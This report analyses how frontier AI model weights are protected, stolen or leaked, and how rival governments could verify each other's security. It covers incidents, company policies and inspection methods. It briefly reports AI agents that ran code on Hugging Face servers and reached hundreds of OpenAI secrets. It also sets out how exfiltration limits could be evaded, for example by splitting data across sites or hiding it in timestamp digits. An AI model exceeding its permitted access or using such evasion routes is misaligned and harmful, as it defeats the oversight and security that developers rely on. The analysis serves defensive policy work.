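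AI companies have long chains of suppliers too. In April 2026 a small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. According to Tom's Hardware, the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits. It had learned these habits from a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. A worker at a contractor was also involved. One security expert told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the controlled release had "failed at its weakest link". The group could use the model but did not obtain its weights.

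Fireworks, which provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals first stole billing information and digital keys. Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and, through it, took datasets and other AI-related data from those machines. Greig reports no theft of frontier weights, but Fireworks' customers lost data through a cloud provider that many of them had probably never heard of.

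### No confirmed theft so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since.

However, weights have leaked through people who were allowed to have them, with no break-in at the developer. In early 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a compressed copy of a model that Mistral had shared with the customer.

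The lack of confirmed thefts is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. Suppose ten holders have each kept a frontier model for three years. If the public learns of every theft, a yearly risk above about 9.5 percent per holder is unlikely, because at that risk the chance of seeing no thefts would be below 5 percent. But if the public learns of only one theft in ten, the same record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 95 percent.

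Ladish believes that most attacks by states go undetected, because leaked NSA target lists include many operations that nobody had reported. In 2024 Ladish expected that states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from AI companies. After the unauthorised use of Mythos, the security expert Lindner told Fortune (2026) that if a random online group could get access, China already had it. Both statements are guesses, and Lindner's concerns access to the model rather than its weights.

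### What developers promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve developers had published by December 2025. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The table summarises what each company said then about protecting weights.

| Developer | Based in | Promise about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | Added security once a model crosses a critical threshold; describes current encryption and access controls |
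| Anthropic | United States | Stop most attackers, including states that do not single it out |
| Cohere | Canada | General controls against malware, phishing and insiders |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | At its two highest levels, resist concerted attempts with state support |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model's capabilities |
| Magic | United States | Make theft extremely difficult for non-state groups, and eventually for states |
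| Meta | United States | For the riskiest models, prevent theft as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |
| Microsoft | United States | For high-risk models, stop most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| Naver | South Korea | None |
| Nvidia | United States | Limit access to essential staff |
| OpenAI | United States | Follow a list of practices, such as access management and auditing |
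| xAI | United States | Stop a motivated non-state attacker, which it says it already does |

These promises are hard to rank because some companies name the attackers they intend to stop, while others list their security measures without saying which attackers those would stop. OpenAI's practices may be stronger than xAI's, for example, but xAI's promise is easier to test.

Few of the policies promise protection against a state that specifically targets the company. Anthropic's standard excludes attacks by such states and by insiders who can already access the systems that process weights. The company planned a stronger standard for defending against states but had not yet written it. G42's policy has the strongest wording, but it applies only to models that need one of its two highest security levels.

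Several promises also depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that could automate its AI research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies let them lower their safeguards if another developer builds an equally dangerous model without those safeguards. These companies are, in effect, asking for a common minimum standard, which an agreement could provide.

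Anthropic's policy also requires the company to document how model copies in a partner's data centre will meet its standard. If country A's developer had faced a similar requirement, someone would have had to examine the cloud company before its technician could sell the model.

None of the twelve companies is Chinese or based in the European Union, although Zhipu AI of China and Mistral of France had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies. A company without a published policy may still have good security. European developers of the most capable models must meet the AI Act's security requirement, and a Chinese company may have protections that neither it nor its government describes in public. In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, though it does not set a required level of security.

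### What intruders reached in October 2026

Outsiders can learn more about a developer's security from an attack than from its policies, which are promises. No outside team seems to have published a test of whether it could steal a frontier developer's weights. The closest thing to such a test is an intrusion that the developer had not requested.

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and messages on Slack, an office chat service. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports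 that the intrusion also exposed some customers' contact and account details.

Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), citing The Washington Post. The company also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications.

Cathedral and Anthropic differ on how hard it was to get in. Cathedral says its agents got in after running for less than 12 hours. Anthropic says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, gave up, and instead attacked a product Anthropic was using. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

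If Anthropic's account is right, a supplier's software was breached and its own was not, much as with the F-35. What the agents reached could still help a thief, because internal messages may reveal who works with the weights and salary records may suggest whom to bribe. But nobody has shown a path from those business systems to the weights. Other companies are also exposed through their suppliers. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone.

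The other incident involved an employee. On September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room and covered with toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the criminal complaint. The authorities arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and allegedly was not authorized to enter the room, where executives regularly discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments. Security staff allegedly found a second, similar recorder in the engineer's bag.

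A former OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors later alleged the engineer had been in contact with the Saudi royal family. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

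TechSpot reported in October that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A microphone couldn't have copied the weights, but it could have picked up algorithmic secrets or the names of people with access to them. The case is little evidence of how well OpenAI guards its weights, but it is a reminder that a spy may already be on staff.

### What insiders estimate

No company publishes its security level, so estimates come from people who know the field. In February 2024, Ladish's "informed guess" was that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3.

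In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3. A few of the most advanced might have had some SL4 protections, while others still seemed much lower. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate.

The two guesses suggest slow progress over those 15 months, though different people made them and neither ranked the companies by name. They are also old for this field. Companies may have improved much since May 2025, but attackers also have better tools, so the same defences now give less protection.

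### A few laggards or a weak field?

A company at SL3 should stop most criminal groups and one at SL2 often won't, so the differences between holders matter a great deal against criminals. They matter much less against a top-priority operation by a leading state, because both levels are far below what RAND thinks is needed to stop one.

The next table uses invented risks for five holders. Against a criminal group, four each have a yearly risk of 1 percent and the fifth has 20 percent. Against a leading state, four each have a risk of 30 percent and the fifth has 60 percent.

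| Measure | Yearly risk of at least one theft by a criminal group | Yearly risk of at least one theft by a leading state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 90.4% |
| Raise the weakest holder to the level of the others | 4.9% | 83.2% |
| Keep only one of the four better holders | 1% | 30% |

Helping the weakest holder removes most of the risk from criminals but hardly changes the risk from a leading state. Lowering that risk to 22.6 percent would require all five holders to reach a yearly risk of 5 percent each. Otherwise, the parties would need fewer holders or an agreement that can survive a theft.

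The estimates are consistent with all holders being weakly protected against leading states and unevenly protected against other attackers, but they don't identify the weakest holder. Most of the evidence concerns a few American developers, because they publish policies and journalists watch them closely. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore don't show that those companies are worse protected than a Chinese developer, a small cloud host or a defence ministry.

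### Could the holders reach SL5?

Experts don't agree on what it would take to stop a theft by a leading state. Among those RAND consulted for its 2024 report, some thought its SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. A common minimum of SL3, which some companies may already meet, would be enough if the first group is right, but if the second is right, SL5 would be a very expensive way to delay a theft. Attacks by a government's own hackers could test the two views, but few governments would publish the results.

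Time is the next obstacle. Ladish cited a suggestion by RAND that some of the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years. It would then finish in 2029, roughly when the SL5 Task Force hopes companies will be ready. In 2025 Thiergart thought the work had to happen within one or two years and had started about three years late. More money can't greatly speed up some of the work, such as designing new chips or changing the habits of staff who are used to sharing ideas freely.

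SL5 could also be very expensive. Ladish guessed in 2024 that it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. If two rivals each had $30 billion a year and only one paid for SL5, it would have $20 billion left for everything else, and the other would have 50 percent more. Strict security also slows research, because fewer people can use the newest model and many experiments need approval first. This would affect safety research too, since much of it consists of testing the most capable models. The slowdown would be much smaller under a halt like MIRI's, because there would be little frontier research to slow. It would remain under Plan A, where companies keep training better models.

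According to Thiergart, companies can't simply copy the methods that governments use for secret projects. Official security clearances take too long, and many of the companies' best engineers are not US citizens. Few engineers would move to a remote desert site, and keeping each team's work secret from the others would make research much less productive.

Thiergart still thinks that SL5, unlike the lower levels, can't be reached without government help. Governments could offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a high level, and intelligence agencies could test the defences. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further and argue that the US government must treat frontier developers' security as its own responsibility. However, government help doesn't guarantee security. The US government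 failed to protect the F-35, and Chinese hackers took 22 million records from its personnel office, including security clearance records.

Cheap AI tools make the problem harder. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a test (Associated Press, in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The test suggests that even classified networks have flaws a capable model can find.

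Models can also breach security from inside a company. In August 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* reported that AI agents had run code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents had also entered OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Thiergart recommends treating AI models as a new kind of insider threat, which means developers have to guard the weights against the model as well as against people.

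The same tools help defenders. Fortune reported in April 2026 that Mozilla had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Defenders have some advantages, since they can search their own source code and fix a flaw before anyone else knows about it. But AI can't harden a building or stop an employee from planting a recorder.

AI tools could also widen the gap between holders. A leading developer can check its own systems with a new model months before outsiders can use it, while a small cloud host has to wait. If criminals get an equally good model in the meantime, the host will be easier to steal from, even if its defences haven't changed. Developers could reduce this risk by using a new model to check the systems of every company that hosts their weights before releasing it.

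## Whether rivals can check each other's security

A developer can insist on checking a host's systems because the host wants its business, but a government has no such leverage over a rival. If China promises that its laboratories meet a common minimum security standard, the United States can rely on that promise only if someone it trusts has inspected the laboratories. Inspectors, however, would learn how the guards, networks and alarms work, which a thief would also want to know.

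*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. One of its examples is Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose the forces protecting his regime. The tradeoff is mild when an inspection is limited to one narrow question and reveals little else. It also matters less if the rival's spies already know what the inspectors would see.

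Security is harder to inspect than most things because the information an inspector needs is nearly the same as the information that must stay secret. An inspector can count chips without learning how to steal them, but has to learn how an alarm system works in order to judge it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, adds that it may be easy to confirm that a data centre could stop a theft of chips, but harder to confirm that it has the much higher security needed to protect model weights.

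Inspectors may also hide serious flaws so that their own government's spies can exploit them. They could report a few minor flaws, sign the certificate and tell their government's hackers about the serious ones. Adding inspectors from other countries would make this harder, since any of them could report the serious flaws, but each extra inspector could also leak what they learn.

### Nuclear advisory missions

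For nuclear sites, governments mostly settled the dilemma in favour of secrecy. The IAEA has carried out more than a hundred advisory missions, all by invitation. After a two-week review in Switzerland, the closing statement quoted by NEI Magazine gave the general verdict that the country had a "well-established national nuclear security regime" in line with IAEA guidance. The detailed findings normally stay with the host.

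Since 2016 the IAEA has also kept a database of good practices from these missions, which now has more than 500 entries. It includes a country's practices only with that country's permission, and only officials designated by each government can read it.

This arrangement helps a country that wants to improve, but a suspicious neighbour learns very little from it because the host decides how much to publish. The parties to an AI agreement could copy the database fairly quickly to help countries improve their security. They would still need another way to establish that a rival's site meets the security floor.

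Compulsory inspections can also stop when relations are at their worst. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then kept inspectors away from them. By early 2026 the IAEA could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Iran told the agency in February that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations" (IAEA, 2026). Iran may well have other reasons to refuse, but a state whose data centres had just been attacked could make the same argument. Checks that need no visitors would then be especially valuable.

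### Six methods and their readiness

| Method | What a pass proves | What the inspected side gives away | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document audit | Required controls exist on paper, and the sampled ones exist in practice | Network plans, access lists, names of key staff | Usable for ordinary controls; no agreed procedure for those specific to AI |
| Resident inspectors | The site follows its rules from day to day | Routines and habits | Long established at nuclear reactors; no public example at an AI data centre |
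| Test attack by a third party | One skilled team failed | Nearly everything to the testers, only the result to the rival | On sale for criminal and some state-level attackers, not for SL5 |
| Hardware attestation | An approved chip had loaded approved software when it received the key | The chip's identity, its software's fingerprint, perhaps its rough location | On sale, but doubtful against leading states |
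| Tamper-resistant weight module | The weights inside have not left the device | The module's design | Research stage, several years from production |
| Jointly built data centre | Nothing has left without both sides' consent | Little about either side's own sites | None exists |

The MIRI report gives time estimates for several of these methods, most of them with low confidence. The estimates assume a political effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They date from November 2024, and no government has made such an effort in the two years since, so the methods are not two years closer to being ready.

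### Auditors, residents and hired attackers

An auditor reads plans and records, interviews staff and then takes samples. If the rules let forty people open the weight store, the auditor checks the system's record of who has access against the list of those forty. The main gap is undeclared copies. A holder can show an auditor every registered copy, but Harack and colleagues point out that it is far harder to show that something does not exist. An audit might have caught the cloud technician's access in the earlier example, but it would probably miss a copy on a researcher's laptop.

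According to *AI Security Priorities*, companies and regulators still lack practical ways to check compliance with AI security standards, which weakens the mandatory audits that Scholefield and colleagues propose.

Each country's regulator could do the audits and give the other side only the results. States would find this the easiest arrangement to accept, but it gives a rival the least assurance, because the regulator may be as reluctant as the laboratory to admit a failure.

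Resident inspectors see things that inspectors on an announced visit would miss, such as a door that staff prop open at night. *AI Security Priorities* points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two inspectors at every operating reactor full-time. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, describes an agency whose inspectors would make sure that nobody sneaks weights out on thumb drives. People on site are well suited to that job, but they are much less likely to notice a flaw in software or a slow theft over the network.

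The closest precedent between rivals is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket-motor plant in Utah. They watched what came out of the gates, so they learned little about how the factories worked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates similar monitoring of data centres as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than two years to set up. But a storage drive, unlike a missile, fits in a pocket, so someone would have to search everyone who leaves the data centre.

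A test attack shows whether the defences found in audits and visits work. A third party that both governments trust would receive floor plans, staff passwords and a description of the network, and then try to copy a dummy file. The holder would get a full account of the attack, but the rival would hear only whether it succeeded. *AI Security Priorities* suggests, as an example, allowing two weeks to fix urgent flaws and four weeks to fix other important ones, followed by a new test. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests.

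A failed attack is weaker evidence of security than it seems. If ten independent attempts all fail, each could still have had a 26 percent chance of success, because at that rate ten failures in a row happen about one time in twenty. Showing with the same 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 2 percent would take about 149 attempts, all of them failures. Nobody could afford that many attacks at SL5 scale. Most teams that could imitate such an attack work for governments, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a team that has worked for the other.

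### Attestation and sealed modules

With attestation, the chips supply the evidence. The weights travel encrypted. Before a chip can unlock them, it must answer a one-time challenge with a signed record of its identity and its loaded software. A separate service checks the signature and releases the key only if everything matches.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version that the company OPAQUE released in September. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. But the 91 tests in its public demonstration check the software's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip.

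A similar method can show roughly where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. Servers in several cities could narrow down the location. The MIRI report estimated that such a system would take two to four years to design and put in place.

Attestation depends on a secret signing key inside the chip. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the key, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. This is a serious problem when the site's owner may be cheating, because the owner has years alone with the hardware. China would also have to trust American chip designs. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. Attestation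 also can't show whether somebody decrypted a copy earlier and took it elsewhere.

A tamper-resistant weight module would reduce how much rivals have to take on trust. *AI Security Priorities* describes a sealed device that stores the weights, does all the computation inside and lets out little besides the model's answers. The device would erase its contents if somebody broke the case. Rivals should find this attractive because the module's design could be public, unlike a building's defences, which depend partly on secrecy. Inspectors could check the module's seal and serial number without learning anything about the site's guards.

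The module would not prevent distillation or protect copies of the weights made before they were loaded into it. The two sides would also have to agree on who holds its keys. Specialist firms cited in the paper estimate that making a device that resists leading states could alone take 18 months to four years. The computing hardware inside it also still needs to be designed.

Simpler seals and sensors could come sooner. Harack and colleagues argue that most of them don't weaken the inspected side's security, because a sensor doesn't need to record what the chips compute to detect that someone has opened a cabinet. But readings of a chip's power use taken a thousand times a second can leak data, while averages over longer periods can't leak it in the same way. Any device that reports continuously to a rival also gives attackers another way in. The Oxford report proposes publishing the designs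 and paying outsiders to find flaws, as software companies already do.

### A data centre that neither side controls alone

Two rivals could also build a data centre together, probably in a neutral country. Both would inspect every component, and nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Each might keep the right to wipe the machines if the other tried to seize them.

A small centre of this kind could check records that are too sensitive to hand over. Suppose an American site logs everything it sends out, including private conversations with users. Each day it gives China a short cryptographic fingerprint of the log, which reveals nothing about the contents but would not match if anyone changed the log. Later, the Americans bring the full log to the joint centre. Software that both sides have examined checks that the log matches the fingerprint, searches it for hidden weights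 and reports only whether it found any. The centre then deletes the log.

A larger centre could hold the frontier models. Both sides would know how well the copies there were protected, because they would have designed the protection together. But neither could be sure that the other had not kept a copy at home. The host country could also storm the building, although it would gain less from doing so if there were a right to wipe the machines.

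Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but they see the main obstacles as security problems with no publicly known robust solutions. The MIRI report allowed one to six years for a mutually trusted centre. Both agree that a great deal depends on such a centre, and the Oxford report calls its feasibility a major crux for verifying AI agreements.

### What a limit of one megabyte a second is worth

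A limit on outgoing data is unusually easy for rivals to check, because it depends on a few cables and the devices attached to them. Each side can put its own limiter on the same cable. Data can then leave no faster than the stricter limiter allows, so neither side has to trust the other's device.

Plan A limits data leaving research sites to about 1 megabyte a second. At that rate, stealing a model assumed to be 10 terabytes would take 10¹³ bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A thief who could use only 1 percent of the channel unnoticed would need 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years.

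More generally,

time = size of the file ÷ (limit × share the thief can use unnoticed × number of sites with a copy).

The thief can work on every part of this except the limit.

| Case | Time to get the whole model out |
|---|---|
| 10 terabytes, 1 megabyte a second, 1 percent of one site's channel | 32 years |
| The thief compresses the file to a quarter of its size | 8 years |
| The thief can use 10 percent of the channel | 3.2 years |
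| The thief takes different parts from ten sites | 3.2 years |
| All three of these changes together | 29 days |
| The thief uses 1 percent of a 200-megabyte channel at a site serving the public | 58 days |
| Somebody carries out a 10-terabyte drive | Minutes |

Nobody knows how large the unnoticed share is. Harack and colleagues warn that a sender could hide data in the last digits of timestamps and other numbers, since those digits normally look like noise. Plan A's public record of outgoing data would let thousands of people search for hidden weights, but it would also let an accomplice anywhere in the world download the record and extract the weights without ever contacting the site.

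The last two rows show the larger weakness. A frontier model also has to run at sites that serve the public, which need much faster connections. Plan A would let only verified model outputs leave these sites, so their protection depends far more on how good that check is than on connection speed. The weights must also travel from the research site to the public one over a fast connection. Inspectors could confirm in an afternoon that a research site's limiter works, but the 32-year figure would still be wrong if the site's guards were careless.

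### How would anyone learn of a theft?

If a theft happens anyway, somebody has to notice it before the other parties can respond. The victim may find traces in its own records, such as a large transfer at an odd hour. A suspicious model may turn up and give the distinctive answer its developer trained into it. Someone inside the covert project may talk, and the MIRI report considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. A rival's intelligence service may learn of the theft before the victim does, but reporting it could expose the service's source.

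Neither the EU's code of practice nor California's law requires anyone to report a security breach to a rival government. The EU code gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office. California gives large developers 15 days, but its law covers a theft of weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

An agreement would have to put the duty to report on every holder, since a cloud host may notice an intrusion before the developer does. The holder might have 24 hours from the first serious suspicion to tell its own government, which would then have 48 hours to tell the other parties. The deadlines have to be short because country B, in the earlier example, had the stolen model running within days. They start only when somebody suspects an intrusion, so they don't help with undetected thefts.

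A first report would need to cover which model was taken, when, and how certain the victim is. The victim could usually report the thief's method later, unless the thief exploited a flaw in a product that other holders also use, which they would need to fix at once.

Victims of model theft have strong reasons to stay silent. *AI Security Priorities* lists legal liability, damage to reputation and the loss of competitive secrets, and finds that existing incident response plans largely omit model theft. Suppose reporting a theft does the victim 10 units of harm, and others discover one concealed theft in ten. The victim then does better to stay silent unless the penalty for concealment is above 100 units. An agreement can raise the penalty, make discovery more likely or reduce the harm from reporting, for instance by protecting those who report promptly from lawsuits. Anonymous reports would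 help less than in other industries, because with three holders everyone could guess who had been robbed.

A government that wants the agreement to survive might also hide the theft of its best model, even though this is what the other parties most need to know. If it disclosed the theft, they might decide that the agreement had failed and resume development.

Forgiving every reported theft would also create a loophole, because a state could give its weights to an ally and claim they were stolen. To tell the difference, foreign investigators would have to examine the site and its records, which brings back the original dilemma when the victim trusts outsiders least.

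### Experiments that rivals could run

The United States and China could test how much an inspection reveals to potential thieves without risking their own models. A neutral country could build a mock facility for storing model weights, put an open-weight model in it and plant 20 security flaws. American and Chinese inspectors would examine it under the proposed rules. Several pairs of equally skilled teams would then try to steal the model, with one team in each pair knowing everything the inspectors had learned. The rules would pass if the inspectors found most of the flaws and the informed teams did hardly better than the others. If the informed teams typically needed two weeks and the others five months, the inspections would be revealing too much.

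Inspectors have no reason to hide what they find at a mock site, so this experiment would not show whether they are honest at a real one. To test their honesty, a holder could add a few harmless decoy flaws to a real facility. Inspectors who failed to report an obvious decoy would be either careless or withholding findings.

The organisers could also measure what share of a data channel can carry stolen data unnoticed. They could put a dummy file behind a real limiter, let outside teams try to smuggle it out in ordinary traffic, and pay them for every megabyte the monitors missed. If the best team managed 0.1 percent of the channel, the 32 years in the example would become more than 300, while at 20 percent they would become about 19 months.

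*AI Security Priorities* calls for research on whether different assessors reach the same verdict about the same company, and whether companies with good scores suffer fewer incidents. Rivals could start with the first question by having two teams separately grade the same ten sites. If the teams disagreed about four of them, a certificate from either team would be weak evidence that a site was secure.

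Reporting needs to be rehearsed too. Both governments could agree to let a third party try, at some point in the next year, to steal a dummy file marked as a frontier model from one site in each country. The organisers would record whether the holder noticed and how many hours it took for the other government to hear about it. Embarrassment could delay the report of a real theft, so the drill's times would be close to the best either side could expect.
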